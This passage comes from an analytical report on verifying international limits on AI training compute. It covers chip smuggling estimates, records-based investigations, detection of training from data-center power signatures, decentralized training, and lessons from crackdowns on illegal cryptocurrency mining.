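American export controls have provided a real test, because they have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and smugglers have had strong reasons to evade them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock, twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The comparison is a little unfair, since the smugglers had several years and faced much weaker controls than the plan envisages, but it shows how much the project's range depends on the assumption of competent enforcement.

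Public allegations account for about 282,000 of the 660,000, and two cases make up nearly 90% of those. In the larger case, American prosecutors charged Supermicro employees with diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. The servers contained an estimated 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. The indictment explicitly claims that $510 million of the servers reached China in April and May of 2025, though other passages suggest at least half of the total did.

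The second case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia had cataloged only about 86,000 at its sites. The 50,000 missing chips are equivalent to 111,000 H100s. Chip accounting worked for this one company because Nvidia had looked inside the data centers. Import data alone would have shown only a large customer. The gap does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted no chips.

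Reporters have also gone directly to the sellers. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips in China, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported sales of over $1 billion between April and July. Selling these chips is legal within China, and sellers have to advertise to find customers, but a government supplying its own secret project would not.

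No one has measured the share of smuggling that investigators detect, so Epoch AI had to assume one. It used a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, guided by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch AI's figure for that year. But Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two estimates were independent.

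Inspecting chips once is not enough either. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, six people told The Information that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was training its next major model on thousands of banned Blackwell chips. Nvidia or its partners had installed and tested the chips in Southeast Asia. Dealers then allegedly took the servers apart, got them through customs under false pretenses and reassembled them in China. An inspector who visited just after the installation would have found everything in order, and the alleged scheme came to light because people talked to the press.

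A developer can also leave the chips where they are and rent them. INF Tech, a Chinese startup, got access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta this way, in a deal worth about $100 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. The Indonesian company Indosat bought the chips after a server supplier had found it a customer, and the arrangement appears to have been legal. A count of chips by owner would correctly list Indosat, in Indonesia, but would not include INF Tech. The chips are equivalent to about 5,800 H100s, enough to pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in seven weeks. In September 2026 Epoch AI began to estimate who uses the world's chips as well as who owns them, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but it started with five of the largest developers,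 which are already well known.

### Reading the public records

Some investigators work only from documents. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were often one item in a much larger contract. In the trade data, C4ADS found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

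C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. All 50 shipments together were worth about half a percent of what prosecutors say the Supermicro scheme alone diverted, which suggests that the undercount is large. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so a smuggler could avoid being counted by writing "computer parts" on a customs form.

Chinese military units also publish what they want to buy. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, found a laboratory that requested sixteen H100s in May 2025 and a unit that wanted a server with H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. They know of hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware, but the requests don't show how much of it the military uses. An earlier study from the same research center, CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, suggests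 that the documents are so explicit because the military hopes to attract commercial suppliers. A secret training project could avoid publishing such requests by buying from suppliers it already trusted.

The largest find came from permit applications. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that operators had described plans to local authorities for 39 data centers in western China with 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* reports that people familiar with American investigations had not known about the construction. Outsiders could therefore learn of the plans from public documents before the chips were in place. But the documents did not show how the operators would obtain the chips, and Bloomberg found no direct evidence of centralized purchasing, as The Decoder noted. An operator may also exaggerate its plans to win land or subsidies,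 so a permit is evidence only of what it hopes to build.

The next table converts these finds into training time, using the same assumptions as before. It treats the 56 university chips as H100s.

| Find | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro scheme | 141,000 | 21 days | Criminal investigation |
| Planned sites in western China | 115,000 | 25 days | Permits |
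| Megaspeed's missing chips | 111,000 | 26 days | Imports compared with Nvidia's inventory |
| INF Tech's rented chips | 5,800 | 17 months | Reporters' sources |
| University purchases | 56 | 143 years | Procurement records |

Grid requests and job advertisements could add to this, though neither has a comparable record of exposing hidden computing. A request for a 50 MW connection may come years before a site opens, and an advertisement for engineers who can run thousands of chips together is a clue to what a building is for.

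| Record | What an analyst can learn | How a violator stays out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement notices | Chip models, buyer, price | Buys privately or through a contractor |
| Customs and shipping data | Quantities, routes, importers | Mislabels goods or splits shipments |
| Company registers | Owners, directors, new shell companies | Uses nominees or secretive jurisdictions |
| Building and environmental permits | Location, generators, sometimes chips | Reuses an existing building, or has the state withhold the file |
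| Grid connection requests | Power and timing | Generates its own power or uses an old factory's connection |
| Job advertisements | Skills, location, rate of growth | Recruits by word of mouth or transfers existing staff |

Each kind of record flags many innocent buildings, but requiring a match in both satellite images and trade or power records removes most of them. Suppose a satellite search of a million buildings leaves a thousand false leads, as in the earlier example, and one ordinary building in a hundred also has a suspicious trade or power record. If the two kinds of error are independent, only ten false leads remain. Requiring both matches also misses more violations. If the satellite search would catch 80% of real sites and the records 50%, only 40% would show up in both. A careful owner would weaken the method more, because someone who disguises the building will usually disguise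 the paperwork too.

### Why some researchers would rather follow chips

Koopmanschap and Barten expect a falling compute threshold to weaken chip tracking less than the search for hidden sites, mainly because smaller buildings are harder to find, while a chip with a serial number can be counted in a building of any size. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several data centers, so the size of any single building is becoming a poorer guide to the size of a run. Scher and colleagues base their draft treaty on chip tracking for a similar purpose, and their institute, MIRI, argues that supplier audits, inspections and whistleblowers would together make large covert projects hard to hide.

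Tracking works best for chips that factories have not yet made. If an agreement lets monitors follow every new chip from the factory to an approved site, investigators have to search only for chips made before it began, and those become outdated as the rest of the world buys better hardware. Until such an agreement exists, each quarter's production adds to the stock of untracked chips.

Citizens can do only part of this work. Epoch AI, a small nonprofit, has estimated the world's stock of chips from public sources, and reporters have found diversions large enough for a frontier training run. But Nvidia, TSMC, the server makers and their distributors hold the serial numbers, customer lists and inventories. To trace a million missing chips to a particular warehouse, an outsider will usually need help from a government with the power to demand those records, or from an employee who has read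 them.

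## From a known data center to a training run

Analysts had good estimates of how much power OpenAI's Stargate buildings in Texas could draw, but the public learned how many chips had trained GPT-6 Astra there only when OpenAI disclosed the number at the model's release. The analysts had measured the site's capacity, which is how much computing it could do, but they could not measure what the chips were computing or for whom.

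A data center can switch its chips from answering customers' questions to training a model just by running a different program. Its owner is often not its user, since developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, sometimes under secret arrangements. Even a perfect analysis of a site may therefore not reveal who uses it or how much, as Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

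An undeclared training run in a known data center would also leave no new permits or chip purchases to find. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 7% of Colossus 2 for a month. Even inspectors inside the building could miss it, and Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity.

A few signals might still give such a run away while it is under way:

| Signal | Who can see it | What else could cause it |
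|---|---|---|
| Rhythmic swings in power draw | Owner, utility, possibly someone on the same local grid | Permitted training, other synchronized computing |
| Weeks of steady high load | Owner, utility | A busy service for customers |
| Heavy traffic between sites | Owner, network carrier | Backups, copying of data |
| Less capacity for customers | Customers | Rising demand, a chip shortage |

### Why training makes the power draw pulse

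Training on thousands of chips proceeds in steps. Each chip processes its share of the data, then all of them exchange results before any can continue. The chips draw more power while computing than while exchanging results, and because they do this in unison, the whole site's power draw rises and falls. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) explains that these swings reach the substation and the site's connection to the grid.

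Estimates of the size of these power swings vary. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing them, describes a job on 50,000 chips that might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) uses a model built from published measurements, in which computing fills 55–80% of each cycle and power drops by about 30% for the rest. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses recordings of real jobs. In one job, on 16 H100s, the swing was about 21% of the chips' power, but it would be only 9% of the total load at the electricity meter because the power used by fans and cooling doesn't rise and fall with the chips' power.

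Answering customers' questions produces a less regular load because requests arrive and finish at different times. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) adds that this work may run on smaller groups of synchronized servers, which makes the swings in load smaller.

### Tests on the chip, the cable and the site's meter

Researchers have tried to recognize training at increasing distances from the chip. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chip's own readings of its power and activity. Their classifier was 98% accurate on average but only 43% accurate on the hardest disguised jobs. The operator's own software collects these readings, so a dishonest operator could substitute readings from an innocent job.

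Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) by clamping a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, they distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training was easiest to recognize when the chip was updating the model's internal numbers. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. For each disguise, they tested a detector trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises and 48–88% for the fourth, which rose to at least 98% after they added a special rule. But someone has to attach the probe, and they tested the method on only one chip.

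A meter on the power supply of a whole site would be more practical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this on simulated data. Its detector cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only slowly from one piece to the next. Each training step waits for the slowest chip, so the frequency of the steps drifts as chips overheat or network links clog. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with no drift but 23% with moderate drift. The tracking method caught at least 96% at every level of drift tested.

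At a setting that gives false alarms in 1% of five-minute recordings, the detector would raise about three a day at an innocent site. Combining a whole day's recordings reduced this to 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. It also helped catch operators who disguised their training. The best disguise fooled the detector in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but the detector caught 87% of such runs within a day. In a small experiment, training a model equally well with that disguise took 93% more computing.

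These results are good, but they depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real data center. Kimpson and colleagues took the training part of the simulation from Ko and Zhu, and designed the inference part without checking it against real recordings. They also looked for rhythms of roughly one cycle per second, while Parshall's real jobs repeated every 10 to 16 seconds, well outside the detector's range. Those jobs were small, and the range can be extended, but the mismatch suggests that the detector needs testing at a real site before anyone relies on it.

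### Has anyone seen training from outside the fence?

Nobody has publicly demonstrated that an outsider can identify a training run from its power signature, though two measurements come close. The first is from Dominion Energy, the utility that serves much of Virginia's data center industry. After a line outage, power swings appeared at a data center's substation and at first looked like a grid stability problem. Longer records showed that the load itself was cycling (Vanfretti, 2026). *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports a frequency of 0.40 Hz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds.

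That is a plausible rhythm for AI work, but the record does not establish that anyone was training a model. Kimpson and colleagues found a component at 0.31–0.45 Hz in the power draw of a single chip running without idle periods, caused by the chip's own power management. They expect this effect to fade when thousands of chips run together, so it is probably not what Dominion saw. Still, it shows how hard it is to infer a cause from a frequency. When a load falls, even measurements at the grid connection can't always distinguish a pause in the work from a switch to backup power, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam.

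The second measurement needed no access to the utility's data. For *Rented Oscillations* (2026), researchers, with permission, made part of one of the world's 20 fastest supercomputers switch between high and low load once a second. The mains voltage in their laboratory, about a kilometer away on the same substation, began to oscillate by 0.2 volts at the same frequency. So a neighbor with a voltage recorder could in principle detect a rhythm from a data center. But the researchers had created the signal and knew what to look for. A neighbor would have to find an unknown rhythm among everything else on the local grid, then work out which building it came from.

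Utilities are much better placed to detect training if they have the right instruments. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026), from the American national laboratory PNNL, finds that the synchronized recorders on many power grids work well for slow oscillations and less well for fast ones. A training rhythm of about one cycle per second is slow by that standard. Ordinary commercial meters, however, measure power thousands of times a second but usually store only 15-minute averages, as Parshall explains, and these don't show the rhythm.

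Even specialists struggle to get such records. At a webinar held by NASPI (2026), a network of grid measurement specialists, one attendee said that load profiles from real data centers are "very hard to come by". This also makes it difficult to build a detector, because nobody outside the industry has many examples of site meter readings from real training.

A run that spans several large campuses might be easier for a grid operator to recognize, because their loads would rise and fall together. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose an index of how much of the variation at several substations follows a common pattern. If N substations have equally variable loads and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then

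index = (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N

The index is 0.33 for three unrelated data centers and rises to 0.87 when the correlation between them is 0.8. The method uses readings that grid operators already collect about once a second, but standard control-room alarms check each substation separately, so they would miss the pattern. Chaudhary and colleagues have tested the method only on a simulated grid with three data centers.

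### Smoothing and permitted training

Large power swings can damage generators and destabilize the grid, so data center owners have good reasons to remove them. EasyRider's design stores energy in each rack of servers, so when the chips' power drops almost instantly, the power drawn from the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds. Some utilities now require smoothing. Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern United States, limits swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. That range includes most of the rhythms described above, and a job that swings between 35 MW and 7 MW would probably exceed the limit.

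The most promising outside signal is therefore likely to weaken over time even if nobody is trying to hide training, and an inspector could not treat smoothing as suspicious. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting the meter between the energy storage and the chips, where the load still pulses, or metering the storage itself, but both require access to the site.

Mixed workloads are less of an obstacle to detecting training, at least in simulation, where Kimpson and colleagues' detector found a run that made up only 20% of the site's AI load. Most known AI companies are allowed to train models, so a verifier would want to know whether a particular run is above the threshold. But the detector can't measure a run's size, and it also responds to permitted training and other repetitive computing.

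The difference between training and inference may become less useful. Developers increasingly improve models by having them attempt problems and learn from the results, which mixes the two. They also use more computing when a finished model answers a question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to separate and that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

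### Steady load, network traffic and missing capacity

Power records with 15-minute averages can still reveal a long, steady load. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) describes training as typically showing a steep rise followed by generally constant high demand. But the US Department of Energy describes regular data centers as having relatively constant demand too, so the two can look much alike once averaging has removed the rapid swings. A steep rise might also mean that the owner has just installed more chips.

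Training across several campuses requires the sites to exchange model updates. A network carrier could see a large, regular flow of data, but not its contents if the owner encrypts it. The biggest cloud companies also have their own fiber lines, so their traffic may not pass through an outside carrier. Baker and colleagues propose devices that would intercept data passing between chips and check it against the operator's declaration. These devices would have to be inside the data center, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware.

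Customers might notice if a company took chips away from them, because answers could become slower, usage limits could tighten and rented chips could be harder to get. But a popular new product has the same effects. A company that needed only 7% of a large site could also free up the chips by postponing some of its own experiments, without affecting any customer.

### Flyorov and the missing articles

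People may also reveal a project by what they stop doing. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union resume its own research. According to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the army recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

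Flyorov could interpret the gap because he knew the field. In 1940, according to the Nuclear Museum, he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without being struck. American scientists did hold back their papers on the discovery of plutonium until after the war (APS News, 2024). TIME even reported during the war that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret and that the *Physical Review* now appeared once a month rather than twice. But it also reported voluntary censorship of all American scientific publications, so a reader without Flyorov's knowledge could have attributed the missing articles to general wartime caution.

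Flyorov drew his inference from open sources three years before the first bomb, which is impressive. But he could infer only that a program probably existed, not its size, location or progress. People also remember him because he was right, and nobody has counted the scientists who drew a similar conclusion from a gap in the journals and were wrong.

The same reasoning is harder to apply to AI companies, which already keep many training methods secret for commercial reasons. Silence would be more informative if it came from a group that had published regularly, especially if several specialists in one subject stopped publishing at about the same time. Hiring is also ambiguous, since a company known for large models is always looking for people who can train them. If well-known researchers moved to an unexpected employer and then published nothing, their former colleagues would probably be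 the first to wonder why.

Another possible clue would be a later product that is better than the company's declared runs can explain. Test scores give only a rough estimate of a run's size, so only a large discrepancy would stand out, and better algorithms or data could cause one without any undeclared run. The clue would also appear only after training had finished, and it would never appear if the company didn't release the model.

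### What outsiders can rule out

Energy use gives outsiders an upper limit on how much computing a site has done. On GB200 chips at 8-bit precision, with the utilization assumed throughout, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 29 GWh. A site with these chips that averaged less than 3 MW over a year could not have completed such a run that year. Colossus 2 uses 29 GWh in 31 hours. Energy records can therefore rule out small or idle sites, but not the large, busy ones where a known company would be most likely to train.

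Baker and colleagues describe a way to account for what the chips at those sites did, if the operator cooperates. The operator declares its work, trusted computers repeat parts of it to check the declaration, and power meters help estimate how much computing the site did in total. If the declared jobs add up to less than that total, the chips did something else as well. The method still has unsolved technical problems, and it would have to be very accurate. At a site the size of Colossus 2, an error of 5% would leave room for an undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP every 39 days.

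Employees who schedule the jobs or work on the model can know about a run without any of this equipment. Until operators accept such monitoring, the public is more likely to learn of an undeclared run in a known data center from these employees than from outside measurements.

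## Smaller and scattered computing

A developer who wants to avoid attention could stay out of large data centers by dividing a training run among many small sites or by waiting until better algorithms make one small site enough.

Some small sites can already train large models. In August 2026 Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) gives the planned duration as about three months. *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that the run uses 11 racks of GB200 chips and will take about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 72 chips per rack, the run needs 792 chips, which draw about 1.7 MW. Its total compute is more than twice the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training, yet the site is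 too small for satellites to pick out. Marin publishes its data, code and progress during the run, but a secret run could use the same equipment.

### How to split a training run

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses "distributed" for a run that one organization coordinates across distant sites, and "decentralised" for one that pools computers from a community without a central coordinator. Both use the same techniques. A government or company training in secret would probably choose a distributed run, because it would not want strangers taking part, but most of the public evidence comes from decentralised runs.

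In the simplest method, every site has a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data, much as individual chips do within a data center. The sites then exchange and average their changes to the parameters, so the copies stay identical.

In ordinary training, this exchange happens after every batch of data, which is far too often to do over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Over a typical home connection, which uploads 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take about eight days. Training the model required about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years at that speed.

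Developers have found two main ways to reduce the data that sites must exchange. Sites can share changes to the model less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges, with only a small loss in quality. Sites can also send less each time by rounding the numbers and sending only the largest changes. Each site keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to a later exchange.

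Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combined the two. Their participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges and compressed each exchange more than 146-fold. Each round had 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication over ordinary internet links, so the chips were working about 94.5% of the time. This much compression also leaves much less traffic for a network carrier to notice.

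A company with its own fiber lines has little need for these techniques. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart at over 96% of the speed of a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW run across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The run would take at most 5% longer than at one campus, and the network would add less than 1% to construction costs. Google DeepMind (2026) has developed a version of DiLoCo that treats distant data centers as loosely connected "islands", so that a hardware failure on one does not stop the others. Splitting a run this way helps a company that can't get enough power in one place, but it does little to hide the run, since each site in Epoch AI's example would still draw at least 300 MW.

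Training is easier to scatter when a model learns by attempting problems. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, and the computers that do this can use a slightly outdated copy of the model without waiting for each other. Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralized training, used more than 800 nodes to generate attempts for its INTELLECT-2 model, and these nodes did four times as much computing as the ones that updated the model. As this kind of training takes up a larger share of a developer's computing, the developer can move more of the total to small sites.

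### The largest runs so far

Training runs over the internet are still far smaller than frontier runs. The table compares three runs with Grok 4, which has the largest published estimate of training compute, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The totals for Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B use the standard approximation of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data.

| Run | Hardware | Training compute | Grok 4 used |
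|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 nodes with 112 H100s in total | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 8,000 times as much |
| Covenant-72B | 17 participants on average, each with at least eight B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,000 times as much |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 nodes, mostly with consumer chips | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 19,000 times as much |

Covenant-72B was the largest run of its kind when Lidin and colleagues published it in March 2026. It scored about as well as K2, a model of similar size trained in a conventional data center with slightly more computing. The comparison is loose because the two models' data and methods differed, but it suggests that scattering the work did not ruin the result.

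Pluralis-8B is smaller but technically more surprising. *Agora* (2026) reports that participants split the model across nodes, so that each node held only one part and nobody had the whole. Participants joined and left freely over 40 days. The run achieved 63% of the efficiency of a conventional run on H100s.

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest decentralized training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. It still doubted that decentralized runs would catch up this decade, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to assemble enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could have completed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed. That would cross the European threshold today, but it is one-fiftieth of a 10²⁷ FLOP frontier run.

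This forecast is less reassuring if a government is doing the training. A state that had diverted 50,000 chips would not need volunteers and could spread the chips across as many buildings as it liked. Its main problem would be that training is less efficient when the chips are separated.

### The price of scattering

DiLoCo works less well with more sites, since each site's copy of the model drifts in its own direction between exchanges. According to Epoch AI, going from one node to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, then

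useful work of N sites ≈ N^0.805 × the work of one site

A hundred sites would do the work of about 41 sites. The next table applies this to a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 293 days, which would need 10,000 H100s if they were all at one site.

| H100s per site | Power per site | Sites needed without losses | Sites needed with losses | Total H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 10 | 18 | 18,000 |
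| 100 | 0.13 MW | 100 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | 625 | 3,000 | 48,000 |

These figures are rough because they extend a result from eight nodes to thousands. The last two rows also assume that each site can hold a full copy of the model, which is optimistic. With common methods, training a trillion-parameter model takes about 16 terabytes of memory, as much as 200 H100s have. If a site had fewer chips, the owner would have to divide the model between sites, as in Pluralis-8B. Nobody has shown that this works at anything like frontier scale.

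Eighteen sites with 1,000 H100s each seem much more realistic. The owner would need almost twice as many chips as at a single site, but each building would have the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

Strict limits are easier to evade in this way. Scher and colleagues' treaty would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. By the same formula, ten such groups could together reach the treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in 293 days. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that an agreement might have to prohibit research on decentralized training because it would undermine verification. A prohibition could slow further progress, but the methods described here are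 already public.

### The same capability from fewer chips

Better algorithms and data also let developers reach a given capability with less computing. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, which people often round to three.

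Suppose that a model takes 100,000 chips today and that the need falls threefold each year. After three years, the same training in the same time takes

100,000 ÷ 3³ ≈ 3,700 chips.

OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra. If they were GB200s, a developer could match that model in late 2029 with about 3,700 of the same chips, drawing less than 8 MW. Satellite detection becomes doubtful below 10 MW, so by then satellites might miss a project that now needs one of the most conspicuous buildings in the world. Newer chips would make the project smaller still.

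After three years, the developer still needs 17,000 chips if the number required halves every 14 months, but only 700 if it halves every five months.

The estimate is also old for a fast-moving field. More recently, Hall reported that Marin's newer training recipe needs 6.7 times less computing in theory than its previous one, and ran 3.6 times faster in practice. The newer recipe uses only part of the model for each token, a technique other developers had already adopted, so some of this gain probably came from catching up with them.

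Savings at the frontier may not carry over to small projects. Scher cites research by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. If an innovation cuts the computing needed tenfold in a huge run but only twofold in a small one, a violator with 3,700 chips will gain less than the average rate implies. An agreement that restricted research would presumably also slow the decline. Neither effect would stop it, so satellites that can help enforce a limit in the first year may be unable to do so a few years later.

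### Which part of enforcement fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how enforcement changes as the computing needed for a violation falls. They divide the work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips already hidden. They conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail first.

The first two tasks get more expensive as more people become able to break the rules, but they do not become impossible at any particular size, and in the worst case inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site. Inspectors have no such fallback when they search for hidden sites, and there are more candidates to check when the sites are smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW worldwide, at least seven times as many as above 10 MW.

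A small site also employs fewer people and attracts less attention, so fewer people could report it. Koopmanschap and Barten mention sensors that pick up sound or ground vibrations, but somebody has to place these near a building already under suspicion.

Their conclusion seems right for the specialized AI chips they studied, but they left out consumer graphics cards, which are scattered through millions of homes and offices and which no one plans to track. People have already trained one model, Pluralis-8B, on such cards over the internet. That training used only about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, so this method is not yet a way around most proposed limits. If it became one, tracking chips from the factory would become less effective.

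Tracking new chips would limit the search to chips hidden before an agreement. But as the compute needed for training fell, those chips could do more each year they kept working.

### Research is harder to find than training

An agreement to slow algorithmic progress would have to detect forbidden research, which needs even less equipment. Scher cites a study by Barnett (2025) of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

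He argues that AI research appears harder to detect than past weapons programs, since chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and it needs relatively few of them. He makes this comparison briefly and does not test it case by case. The claim is plausible for small experiments, which leave no equivalent of a uranium enrichment plant, but weaker for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which still takes thousands of chips and several megawatts.

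Scher also gives reasons why small-scale research might not get a violator very far. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which are worth pursuing. The people able to advance the frontier probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for an agency to watch. But AI systems are taking over more of this research, and a project that relied on them would need fewer people who might reveal it.

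### The search for illegal cryptocurrency mines

Governments have already tried to find hidden computing on a large scale in their campaigns against cryptocurrency mining. Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that guess numbers until one earns a reward. Like AI chips, these machines use a lot of electricity and give off heat and noise.

The University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had about three quarters of the world's Bitcoin mining capacity in September 2019 and still had nearly half in early 2021. China's cabinet called for a crackdown in May 2021, and the central government confirmed a nationwide ban that September.

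Inner Mongolia had earlier ordered its mines to close by the end of April. In May it opened a hotline for the public to report any that remained. It asked for tips about miners, their landlords, people who obtained electricity illegally, and mining companies that posed as data centers to get cheap land and power. The last category resembles secret AI training, where the building is visible but its owner lies about its purpose. It is unclear how many mines the hotline exposed.

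Cambridge's researchers concluded that many Chinese miners had probably never stopped during the national crackdown, and had used foreign proxy servers to hide their location until they felt safe enough to connect directly. The researchers had located miners by the internet addresses they used to connect to mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and share the rewards. By this method, China's estimated share of mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, jumped to 22% in September, and was still 21% in January 2022. Nobody could have rebuilt enough capacity in a month to explain the September jump.

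The Bitcoin network was drawing very roughly 14 GW at the time, so a fifth of it would be almost 3 GW, three times the current draw of Colossus 2. A government with control of the power grid and an extensive police force had failed to eliminate that much computing. Cambridge's researchers said miners hid mainly by using small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity.

Some also had help from officials, and electricity records are of little use to investigators if the people who keep them are part of the scheme. In Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, the Communist Party chief supported a mining company that used about a tenth of the city's electricity, and officials falsified consumption statistics to hide it. A Chinese court sentenced the party chief to life in prison in 2023 for bribery and abuse of power.

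Malaysia has had more success in finding small sites. Cryptocurrency mining is legal there, but many miners bypass their meters to steal electricity. In late 2025 the energy ministry reported that the national utility had found 13,827 premises doing this since 2020, with losses of about $1.1 billion. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about 800,000 kilowatt-hours per site. If a typical mine ran for a year before the utility found it, it drew about 90 kilowatts, roughly as much as 70 H100s. The utility therefore found thousands of sites far too small for satellites to recognize.

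It could do so mainly because the miners were stealing electricity. A meter at a local substation records how much goes out, and if customers' bills add up to much less, someone nearby is taking the rest. Investigators then narrow the search with thermal drones and handheld sensors. Neighbors have helped by complaining about noise, including recorded birdsong that some miners played to drown out their machines.

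Iran pays people to report illegal cryptocurrency mining. It licenses some mines, but subsidized electricity has attracted many more without a license. In 2021 President Rouhani said that unlicensed mines made up about 85% of the total. In 2024 the state power company offered roughly $20 for each illegal machine reported. By then it had found more than 200,000 illegal machines, yet illegal mining continued on a large scale. Rewards and inspections can evidently expose many machines without ending illegal mining.

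### Where the comparison fails

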